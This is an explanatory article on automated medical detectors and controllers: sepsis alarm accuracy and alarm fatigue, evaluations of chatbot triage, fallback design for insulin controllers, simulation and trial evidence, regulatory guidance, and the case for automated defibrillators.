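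Whether it is acceptable for only 0.9% of alarms to be real depends on who receives them. If the device checks its wearer once an hour, she gets a false alarm about every six weeks, which she may not mind if she can cancel it. If a million people wear the device and every alarm goes to an ambulance service, the service receives about 24,000 false alarms a day and 216 real ones.

### Alarm fatigue

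Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, when most of the alarms they receive are false. With the sepsis alarm in the first calculation, a nurse who checks every patient it flags will find no sepsis about seven times out of eight. After a few weeks, she might reasonably finish what she is doing before she goes to look. That saves time on the false alarms, but it also delays her response to patients who do have sepsis.

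*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model, and attributes this to workload as well as alarm fatigue. If the model caught a third of sepsis cases and staff acknowledged alerts at random, only about 4% of patients with sepsis would have had an acknowledged alert. The real share was probably higher, because staff are more likely to respond when a patient looks ill. Some staff may also have treated patients without acknowledging the alert.

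Alarm fatigue can cancel out an improvement in sensitivity. Suppose the hospital with 10,000 patients lowers its alarm threshold, which raises sensitivity from 33% to 60% and lowers specificity from 83% to 60%. Alarms increase from 1,812 to 4,140. If staff used to respond to 60% of alarms and now respond to 30%, they reach 126 patients with sepsis, down from 139. These response rates are invented, but a hospital could measure its own, and it needs them to tell whether a more sensitive setting is safer.

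Some hospitals suppress repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but positive predictive value stayed low because silencing some alerts doesn't make the others more accurate. A patient who gets worse during those eight hours also won't set off another alert.

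A low PPV is easier to tolerate when the response is quick and harmless. A nurse can check eight patients to find one with sepsis if each check takes two minutes. Giving all eight strong antibiotics would be much harder to justify, so a detector that is good enough to prompt a bedside check may not be good enough to start treatment.

### Sepsis alarms since 2018

Sepsis is a natural target for automatic detection because it is common and needs quick treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

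Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent validation on hospital inpatients. At the standard alarm threshold, the model missed two thirds of the cases (33% sensitivity) and seven out of eight alarms were false (12% positive predictive value), as *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) notes.

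The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins with help from nurses and intensive-care doctors, produced more encouraging results in 2022. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters at several sites. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left it unaddressed. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, reports that patients received antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

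The study does not show that TREWS caused the whole difference in deaths. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes it as a cohort study, meaning that the researchers observed which alerts got a quick response rather than assigning them at random. Doctors may have responded fastest to patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat. A ward with enough staff to answer alerts promptly probably gives better care in other ways too. Both groups of patients had alerts, so comparing them can't show what would have happened without the system.

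A trial in Thailand avoided that problem by randomly assigning groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning sepsis alert. In the alert group, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% in the other group. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to 5.5 percentage points. The trial took place at a single centre, but it is better evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can speed up treatment. Only three of the 11 studies in the same review measured a model's effects on care or patients as well as its accuracy.

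Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients' records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. About 3% of the encounters involved sepsis. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

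| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical lead over the formal definition | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Typical lead over the doctors' first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

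The revised model is better than the original, which had a PPV of only 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity and sites. Its AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.92 against the formal definition to 0.80 to 0.90 against the earlier deadline of the doctors' first order, so it was detecting more than the doctors' own suspicions. But lead times varied a lot, and for about a quarter of the patients it correctly flagged in Oregon, the alarm gave doctors no head start.

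MetroHealth had the highest specificity but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital comparing only their PPVs could conclude that the model worked better in Oregon, although its AUROC was higher at MetroHealth.

These PPVs also make the alarm look more useful than a nurse on the ward would find it. They count each hospital stay once, and a stay counts as a success if any score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began. At Michigan, half of the patients had 93 or more scores, each of which could set off an alarm. Staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, or four to eight to find one that began at any time during the stay. Predicting sepsis over the whole stay may be good enough for putting a patient on a watch list, but not for calling a doctor to the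 bedside.

The researchers' definition of sepsis may have made the model look more accurate than it was. It required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so patients with sepsis whom nobody treated did not count as misses. A false alarm could also count as correct if it prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing kidneys but no infection, because the patient could then meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Sepsis rates at the four sites did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small.

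The study did not measure whether the revised model saved lives. Wong and colleagues say its AUROC was generally lower than published figures for TREWS and two other newer models, COMPOSER and SepsisWatch, though comparisons between studies of different patients are rough. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review, advises hospitals to check sensitivity and PPV at the thresholds they would use, because AUROC summarises performance over every possible threshold.

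### Chatbots and emergencies

People describe symptoms to consumer chatbots and ask what to do, which makes the chatbots a kind of emergency detector. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. A chatbot can fail these people through under-triage, which means directing them to less urgent care than they need, or over-triage, which means directing them to more urgent care than they need.

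OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. On 23 February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a study in *Nature Medicine* reporting that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* called the study the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

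The researchers wrote 60 short patient descriptions, or vignettes, covering 21 medical specialties. Physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to agree on the right level of urgency for each, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*. The vignettes came in pairs, one with measurements such as blood results and the other with only symptoms and history. The researchers gave the chatbot 16 versions of each vignette, varying details such as race, gender and access to care, which produced 960 responses. The chatbot could not ask questions and had to pick one of four lettered options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

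ChatGPT Health did well on stroke and on anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The emergencies it missed were asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. It also recommended more urgent care than needed in 64.8% of the non-urgent cases that patients could have managed at home.

Its suicide warnings were inconsistent, and Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, said they appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves.

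According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI had already said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". After the study appeared, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the study tested immediate decisions in a controlled setting, whereas in real conversations the user and the chatbot often ask follow-up questions that change the assessment.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined ChatGPT Health's headline under-triage rate of 51.6% more closely. Only four of the 60 vignettes had the emergency department as the sole correct answer, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis. Each had 16 versions, giving 64 responses in total. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of them, and 28 of those 33 were for asthma. The headline rate is therefore the average of an 88% rate for asthma and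 a 16% rate for ketoacidosis.

The researchers also gave one version of all 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer, with these results for the four emergency vignettes:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A letter, under the original test's rules | 17% |
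| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% |

To score the free text, two other AI models converted each answer to one of the four letters. In the rewritten cases, every answer they marked as under-triage was one they had converted to "within 24 to 48 hours". For the two symptom-only vignettes, the tested models had told patients to be seen that day, often adding that they should go to the emergency department if a test result was high or they got worse. The four-letter scale has no option for "today", so part of the 50% comes from the scale.

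A physician who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed with the original study about the asthma case, in which the patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If the physician is right, many of the 33 answers scored as failures gave reasonable advice.

For these reasons, 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in real use. This evidence doesn't show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models and their physician reviewed only a small sample. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions has some support, since 37% of the free-text answers asked the patient a question and 60% made more urgent advice depend on information the patient hadn't yet given. But a person with ketoacidosis may have no meter or be too confused to reply. *CARE-Bench* tests chatbots on conversations in which the patient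 reveals information in stages, which is closer to the situation OpenAI describes.

Other tests in 2026 found lower rates of under-triage, though they used different cases and standards. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in 8% of ChatGPT-5.5's 50 high-risk responses, 16% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 50 and 22% of Grok 4.1's 50. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognised emergencies well. Half of the 50 urology vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everybody to the emergency department would have caught them all and scored 50%. Few people who ask a chatbot about their health have an emergency, so over-triage would matter far more in practice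 than it did in this test.

Good triage advice helps only if the patient then gets care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, reports that 53% of the patients one tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department in the next 48 hours. Either the tool was often wrong or many patients ignored it. None of the studies in the review reported a serious injury caused by AI triage, but their under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because they defined under-triage differently.

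### New patients, hospitals and equipment

An average can hide poor results for some groups. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, models chose an acceptable level of care for 85% of the vignettes with measurements but only 73% of those with symptoms alone. The models were more than twice as likely to over-triage as to under-triage when they had measurements, but slightly more likely to under-triage than to over-triage when they had only symptoms. People who have no thermometer, glucose meter or recent blood test therefore face a greater risk of missed emergencies, and many of them probably have less access to doctors.

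Prejudice in medical records can also affect a detector. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired real emergency patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, although only one of each pair later got worse. The researchers asked AI models which patient should be seen first, then changed a single detail in the record. Across 221,556 such tests, a stigmatising label pushed some of the high-risk patients down the queue.

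Wong and colleagues compared how Epic's revised sepsis model performed across age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. The model seemed to work less well for people who developed sepsis after admission than for those who arrived with it, a difference that a check limited to demographic groups would miss.

Accuracy can also differ greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that in outside tests of Epic's first sepsis model, AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models scored lower in real hospitals than Epic had reported, and that the results varied widely.

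Tuning the revised model on local records did not remove the differences between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer alarms but missed more than 40% of its cases, and its staff might have taken the lower number of alarms as a good sign.

Hospitals also differ in how soon they collect the data a model needs. Epic's revised model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who met the sepsis definition before that result was available (10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan). The sensitivity of 60% leaves these patients out, so at Michigan the model gave a usable early warning for only about 42% of all sepsis cases (60% of the remaining 70%).

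New equipment can also cause missed alarms. Suppose a rule sounds an alarm at 38.0°C, and the hospital buys thermometers that read 0.3°C lower than the old ones. A patient with a temperature of 38.2°C now registers as 37.9°C, and no alarm sounds. Repeating the original software tests would not reveal the fault, so staff would have to compare readings from the old and new thermometers.

Changes in how staff diagnose or record an illness can make a detector appear to improve or get worse when it has done neither. If doctors begin ordering cultures and antibiotics for milder fevers, more patients will meet the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. Some alarms that would have counted as false before will then count as correct, and PPV will rise without any benefit to patients. A hospital that tracks PPV therefore also needs to track how often its doctors order those tests and drugs,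 and to have clinicians review a sample of records.

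## Machines that adjust doses continuously

An insulin controller uses closed-loop control, in which a device repeatedly measures the patient and changes treatment by itself. A nurse can ignore a false sepsis alarm, but the controller acts on its own readings. If it recalculates every five minutes, it makes 288 dosing decisions a day, many while its wearer is asleep.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides them into three parts: a sensor that measures the patient, an algorithm that works out the treatment, and an actuator that delivers it. In automated insulin delivery, these are a glucose sensor worn on the skin, a program on a phone or pump, and the insulin pump. Other closed-loop devices adjust oxygen on a ventilator or the drugs that control blood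 pressure.

Some machines react to a patient without being closed-loop controllers. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers closed-loop medical devices in its standard IEC 60601-1-10. An amendment to the standard (IEC, 2020) classes a pump as a safety interlock if it only stops or slows an opioid infusion when the patient's oxygen level falls. A pump that also restarts the infusion by itself when oxygen recovers is a closed-loop controller, because it then determines that the patient can have more of the drug.

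### How an insulin controller sets a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. With too little insulin, their glucose rises and they can develop ketoacidosis. With too much, they become hypoglycaemic, meaning that their glucose is too low, and may have a seizure or lose consciousness. Controllers differ in detail, but a simplified dosing cycle has six steps:

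1. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells under the skin, which *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes as "a noisy proxy" for glucose in the blood.
2. The algorithm forecasts where glucose is heading.
3. It calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to the target.
4. It subtracts active insulin, which is insulin the wearer has already received that is still working.
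5. It reduces the dose if the result is above a set ceiling.
6. If it forecasts low glucose, it suspends delivery.

Suppose the reading is 180 mg/dL and steady, the target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and 0.6 units are still active:

insulin needed = (180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units

dose = 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 units

Without the subtraction, the device would give 1.4 units on top of the 0.6. Insulin acts slowly, so the reading five minutes later would still be about 180 and the device would give another 1.4. The wearer would then have 3.4 units active, enough to lower glucose by 170.

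Real controllers use more elaborate forecasts. CamAPS HX, a phone app from CamDiab, uses model predictive control, which calculates the likely effect of possible doses, chooses the best, and starts again when new readings arrive. According to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, the app also estimates the wearer's insulin sensitivity and how long insulin stays active. The 50 in the example would therefore be the device's own estimate, which could be wrong.

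Suspension has a limit too, because the pump can't remove insulin that is already in the body. If glucose is 100 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 60 in 20 minutes, so the controller stops the pump. If the insulin already in the body is enough to cause a low, the device can only sound an alarm, which won't help unless the wearer wakes up and eats some sugar.

### When the sensor is wrong

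Suppose the wearer's true glucose in the same example was 120 mg/dL. The new dose brings active insulin to 1.4 units, which lowers glucose by 70 mg/dL to 50, well below the usual low-glucose threshold of 70. With a correct reading, the device would have given no more insulin, and the 0.6 units already active would have lowered glucose to 90.

If the device gives the full dose and its estimate of insulin sensitivity is right, the result depends only on the target and the sensor's error:

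final glucose = target − (reading − true glucose)

final glucose = 110 − (180 − 120) = 50

A target of 140 would leave the wearer at 80 after the same error, but it would also keep glucose higher whenever the sensor was working properly. An error in the other direction is less urgent. If the sensor showed 120 when the true value was 180, the device would give nothing and glucose would settle at about 150.

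A plausibility check tests whether glucose could have changed as much as the sensor reports since the last reading. If the reading jumps from 121 to 180 in five minutes, the controller can reject it, because glucose normally rises much more slowly. The check won't catch a sensor that drifts upwards by 60 over several days, because each reading is plausible given the one before. Comparing the sensor with a finger-prick blood test would reveal the drift.

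Dose ceilings limit the damage from errors that get through. With a ceiling of 0.3 units per dose, a false reading that lasts for one cycle leaves the wearer with 0.9 units active and glucose falling toward 75. If false readings continue, the device gives another 0.3 units and then 0.2, and within ten minutes the wearer has the same 1.4 units active as before.

A ceiling on the total dose handles persistent errors better. The FDA suggests counting everything delivered over time, including the part "the body has not yet responded to". In the example, a ceiling of 1.0 unit of active insulin would leave glucose at 70. If the reading of 180 were correct, the same ceiling would leave the wearer at 130 until the device could safely give more.

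### Operating limits and fallback

A system's operating limits are the patients, drugs, doses and conditions for which it has been shown to be safe. For an insulin controller, they might cover the wearer's age, the type of insulin, the range of daily doses and the model of sensor. Fallback is the safer state a system enters when it leaves those limits or loses an input it needs.

FDA defines a fallback mode more narrowly, as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. This definition omits cases where a wearer leaves the operating limits while every part of the device is working. Designers therefore have to decide how the system will detect that it has crossed each limit and what it should do next.

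| Event | Can the controller notice? | Useful response by the device | What the wearer may need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor signal | Yes, almost at once | Change to a preset rate, or stop if glucose was low or falling | Test glucose by finger prick and restore the signal |
| Blocked insulin line | Often late | Sound an alarm, since no insulin can get through | Replace the line and inject insulin another way |
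| Exercise | Only from falling glucose, unless the wearer announces it | Raise the target and give less insulin | Announce the exercise early and carry sugar |
| Unannounced meal | Only after glucose starts to rise | Increase insulin, within limits | Enter the meal, if the system allows it |

A lost signal is the easiest of these to detect. In FDA's example, a sensor disconnects, and the device warns the user and continues treatment at a predetermined level. The screen should show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. If an insulin user injected 2 units with a pen during the gap, a controller with no record of that dose could give up to 2 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 100 in the worked example.

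A blocked line makes the controller's records wrong. In the worked example, suppose the pump tries to deliver 0.8 units and none reaches the wearer. At the next reading, the controller counts 1.4 units as active and gives no more, although only 0.6 are working. Subtracting active insulin prevented an overdose earlier, but here it delays treatment. Once glucose has risen far enough, the controller orders more insulin, which doesn't arrive either. FDA recommends telling users when a device has delivered at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. This alert would eventually expose a blockage, but a detector in the pump could do so sooner.

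Exercise can make the body more sensitive to insulin. If each unit now lowers glucose by 80, the 1.4 units in the example lower glucose from 180 to 68, even though the sensor and pump are accurate. If the wearer announces the exercise and the device raises its target to 150, the device gives no new insulin, and the 0.6 units already active lower glucose to 132. CamAPS HX has an optional "Ease Off" setting that reduces dosing intensity in situations like this.

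Most commercial automated insulin delivery systems are hybrids, which automate the background supply of insulin but rely on the wearer to enter meals. People often misjudge meals or forget to enter them. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* calls detecting unannounced meals one of the most complex challenges for full automation.

If nobody enters a meal into the controller, it can respond only after glucose starts to rise. The insulin then acts too late to keep glucose from going too high, and it may still be working after the body has absorbed the food, which can cause low glucose a few hours later. Giving a larger dose at the first sign of a rise would help with real meals but do more harm when the rise came from a faulty sensor. Setting the threshold of a sepsis alarm involves much the same trade-off, except that here nobody checks the patient before the machine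 acts.

### When stopping is dangerous

When an automated insulin pump can't rely on its glucose signal, its fallback should take account of the last reliable readings. Stopping insulin is often right for a short time, because insulin the wearer has already received keeps working and glucose usually rises slowly. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis. If the signal disappears at midnight while glucose is 250 mg/dL and rising, a preset rate is probably safer than none, whereas stopping is safer if glucose is 80 mg/dL and falling.

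Drugs that support blood pressure leave much less time to respond to a fault. Patients in intensive care may depend on a continuous infusion of a drug that wears off within minutes. If a pressure sensor comes loose and the controller stops the infusion, the patient's blood pressure may collapse before a nurse arrives. It would usually be safer to continue at the last steady rate and sound an urgent alarm, although that rate could become wrong if the patient's condition changed.

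A fallback has to keep the patient safe until somebody takes over. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. A fallback that is adequate in hospital could be inadequate at home, because a nurse in intensive care might respond in two minutes, while an insulin user who sleeps through the alarm might not respond until morning.

A controller that works well can also hide a patient's deterioration. Suppose a patient is bleeding and the controller keeps raising the dose of a drug to hold blood pressure steady. The pressure alarm stays silent. Without the controller, a nurse would have noticed either the falling pressure or the repeated need for more drug. The FDA recommends showing users how much drug the device is giving, with alarms where necessary, so that they can notice deterioration even when the reading is normal.

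### Testing on virtual patients

Ordinary software tests check whether each part of a program works as intended. They can't show how a dosing algorithm and a patient's body will affect each other over several hours, as *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* points out. Developers therefore connect the algorithm to a simulated patient. The simulator calculates how meals and insulin affect the patient's glucose and sends the algorithm a reading. The algorithm then chooses the next dose, which the simulator uses in its next calculation.

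In 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop insulin control. The simulator had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers drew the patients' characteristics from distributions that described people with type 1 diabetes, and they also modelled sensor and pump errors, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Simulating 24 hours for one patient takes under two seconds, so a developer can simulate a day for all 300 within ten minutes and can include faults and missed meals that would be dangerous to test on a person.

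The simulator can test only what its model includes. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. A controller that gave too much insulin at one time of day could have passed every test. The 2017 version added this daily variation, including the dawn phenomenon, a rise in glucose in the early morning.

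*Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, warned that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in people. According to the review, simulation is useful for testing extreme situations and stability, and for ruling out poor designs. Controllers still need human trials, but probably only after they pass tests on virtual patients.

Manufacturers also have to show that the simulated patients are realistic enough for the test. FDA recommends comparing a model's predictions with data that its developers did not use to build it, and generally expects manufacturers to evaluate a controller with a different model from the one they used to design it. These checks are especially important for controllers that learn, because a learning algorithm can become good at treating simulated patients by exploiting simplifications that don't hold for real ones.

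*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes a learned controller with a separate limiter on its doses. Its developers tested it on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, using an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator. Tests on twenty simulated people can justify further work, but they are a weak basis for using the controller to dose real patients.

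### Trials in people

Most insulin trials measure time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also count episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, usually defined as low glucose for which the person needs someone else's help. These episodes matter more for safety, but they are so rare that none may occur in a small trial.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials covering 786 adults. Type 2 diabetes is the more common form, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Compared with conventional insulin delivery, automated systems increased time in the normal glucose range by 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day. Nearly all of the gain came from less time with high glucose.

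Fully automated systems, which don't need the wearer to enter meals, have had smaller tests. A Cambridge group gave CamAPS HX to 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis, a group with an average age of 68. Each person spent 20 days on the automated system and 20 on conventional treatment, in random order. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* gives these results:

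| | Fully automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 52.8% | 37.7% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The automated system increased time in the target glucose range by more than three and a half hours a day, though participants still spent nearly half their time outside it. The algorithm may not account for all of the improvement, because participants also used a faster-acting insulin during automated treatment and couldn't see their sensor readings during conventional treatment.

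One participant had a severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm wasn't operating. An evaluation of the algorithm's dosing could reasonably leave that event out, but an evaluation of the whole system's safety should count it, because interruptions are part of using the system and its fallback is supposed to cover them.

Interruptions happen even under close supervision. In the Pancreas4ALL trial, 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes at a residential camp used a locked version of AAPS, an open-source controller. They spent three days entering the carbohydrates in each meal, three days describing meals only roughly, and three days entering nothing, in random order. Across the three methods, the system was in control 95% of the time, leaving more than an hour a day when it was not.

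*Fully closed-loop systems* reports an average time in range between 79.9% and 83.3% for each of the three methods tested, with no serious adverse events. This is encouraging for people who forget to enter meals. But the trial covered only 144 days of use in total. If each participant would normally have one severe low a year, a group of 16 would probably have none in nine days. The trial was also too small to detect modest differences between the methods.

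A larger trial, COYOTE, is designed to compare CamAPS HX with standard insulin treatment in 244 adults with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks. Both groups will use a continuous glucose sensor, so one of the doubts about the dialysis trial won't apply. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, the trial's protocol, sets HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months, as the main outcome. If everybody completes the trial, the automated group will provide about 61 years of use, about 150 times as much as Pancreas4ALL. That would make severe lows much easier to detect, although HbA1c can't reveal them because it reflects an average.

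Trials also can't rule out faults that appear after a product goes on sale. The COYOTE system combines a sensor from Abbott, a pump from Ypsomed, an app from CamDiab and the user's phone, so a fault in any one company's product can affect the dose. An error that matters little when a person reads a sensor occasionally can be dangerous when a machine acts on every reading. FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers check recalls and injury reports for any marketed device they build into a loop, and assess whether known faults would be more serious in the loop. They should also have a process for noticing when another company changes its component.

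### Sedation and the limits of approval

Hospitals may not adopt an automated device even after regulators approve it. In 2013, the FDA approved Sedasys, a Johnson & Johnson machine that gave the sedative propofol to patients having procedures such as colonoscopies. The company withdrew it in 2016 after weak sales, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the device was unsafe.

Sedation also shows why a fallback that works for one drug may not be enough for another. Too much propofol can stop a patient breathing within minutes. The first response is to stop the infusion, and the drug wears off quickly, but the patient may need someone to open the airway or support breathing before it does. A hospital using an automated sedation machine therefore still needs a person with those skills close by, which reduces the savings from automating the dose.

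### What the FDA guidance and the IEC standard require

FDA's 2023 guidance is not legally binding, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation. Manufacturers are still legally required to verify and validate their designs. FDA's revised quality rules, which took effect in February 2026, incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for managing the quality of medical devices. The guidance predates that change, and FDA tells manufacturers to check the current rules alongside it.

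The IEC standard is voluntary as published, but a manufacturer that claims to meet it has to satisfy every requirement marked "shall". Under the IEC amendment, the manufacturer must:

- describe how patients respond to the treatment, including differences between patients and changes within one patient
- build a mathematical model of that response if practicable, justify it and state its uncertainty, or else justify the assumptions used instead
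- describe each of the controller's modes of operation
- explain why any patient model used in validation is credible enough for that purpose
- provide a way to log the target, the controller's output, the controlled measurement and any other patient measurement that the controller uses.

The log is particularly useful after an accident. In the false-reading example, it would show a target of 110, a reading of 180 and a dose of 0.8 units, so an investigator could see that the calculation was right and the reading was suspect. The FDA also recommends recording mode changes and user interventions, which would help explain a severe low like the one in the dialysis trial.

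FDA also asks how automated care will differ from what clinicians do now. A doctor might examine the patient and consider several measurements, while a controller may use only one. If a controller follows a dosing rule from a clinical study, its manufacturer should check whether it applies the rule as the study did. A rule that was safe when clinicians changed an infusion once an hour may not be safe when a machine changes it every minute, because the machine may raise the dose again before the last increase has taken effect.

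FDA recommends tests that combine normal conditions with foreseeable worst cases, such as a noisy sensor, a failed pump and a change in the patient's other treatment. The manufacturer should tell users the conditions under which it validated the device and what each fallback mode requires of them. If the instructions rely on a user to recognise danger and step in, FDA wants test results showing that people can do so. Some of that testing may have to happen during real care, because people's mistakes with automation are hard to predict from a simulation.

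Neither document fully covers controllers that learn from data. The original standard, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2007), applies to neural networks as well as simpler algorithms, and warns that classical software validation may not be enough for closed-loop controllers in general. IEC is developing a second edition. FDA's guidance asks manufacturers to describe how a learned controller was trained and show that the training data represent the intended patients, but it makes no specific recommendations for machine learning. It advises manufacturers to discuss the design and test plan with the agency.

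## When a machine may respond to an emergency without waiting for a person

Checking a machine's decision takes time, and in some emergencies the patient can't spare it. Two Google researchers, Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, write that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation. The argument for letting a machine respond by itself has four premises:

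1. Delay costs lives.
2. The detector is accurate on the people it checks.
3. A wrong response is mild, or somebody can cancel it.
4. No qualified person would act in time.

If all four premises are true, waiting for approval is likely to do more harm than acting. A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. For example, a sepsis alarm's inaccuracy matters less if the alarm only prompts a bedside check. Whether the premises hold also depends on the setting. A nurse on a hospital ward may reach a patient within seconds, so a device that is justified at home could be unnecessary there.

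### External defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping, and an electric shock may restore a normal beat. A shock doesn't help patients in asystole, whose hearts have no electrical activity. They need chest compressions and drugs.

An automated external defibrillator picks up the heart's electrical signal through its pads. Its software filters out interference and measures the size, speed and regularity of the waves over several seconds. If the waves look like ventricular fibrillation, the device charges and either advises a shock or delivers one. The American Heart Association's performance goals are a sensitivity above 90% for coarse (large-wave) ventricular fibrillation and a specificity above 99% for normal rhythm. The second goal is stricter because a shock can disrupt a heart that is beating properly.

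Small waves are harder to classify. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest whose upper heart chambers were quivering while the lower ones beat slowly. The defibrillator at first correctly withheld a shock. When the lower chambers stopped beating for a while, it misclassified the small waves from the upper chambers as ventricular fibrillation and delivered a shock. This model responded to smaller waves than other defibrillators did, which helps it detect faint fibrillation but makes this kind of mistake more likely.

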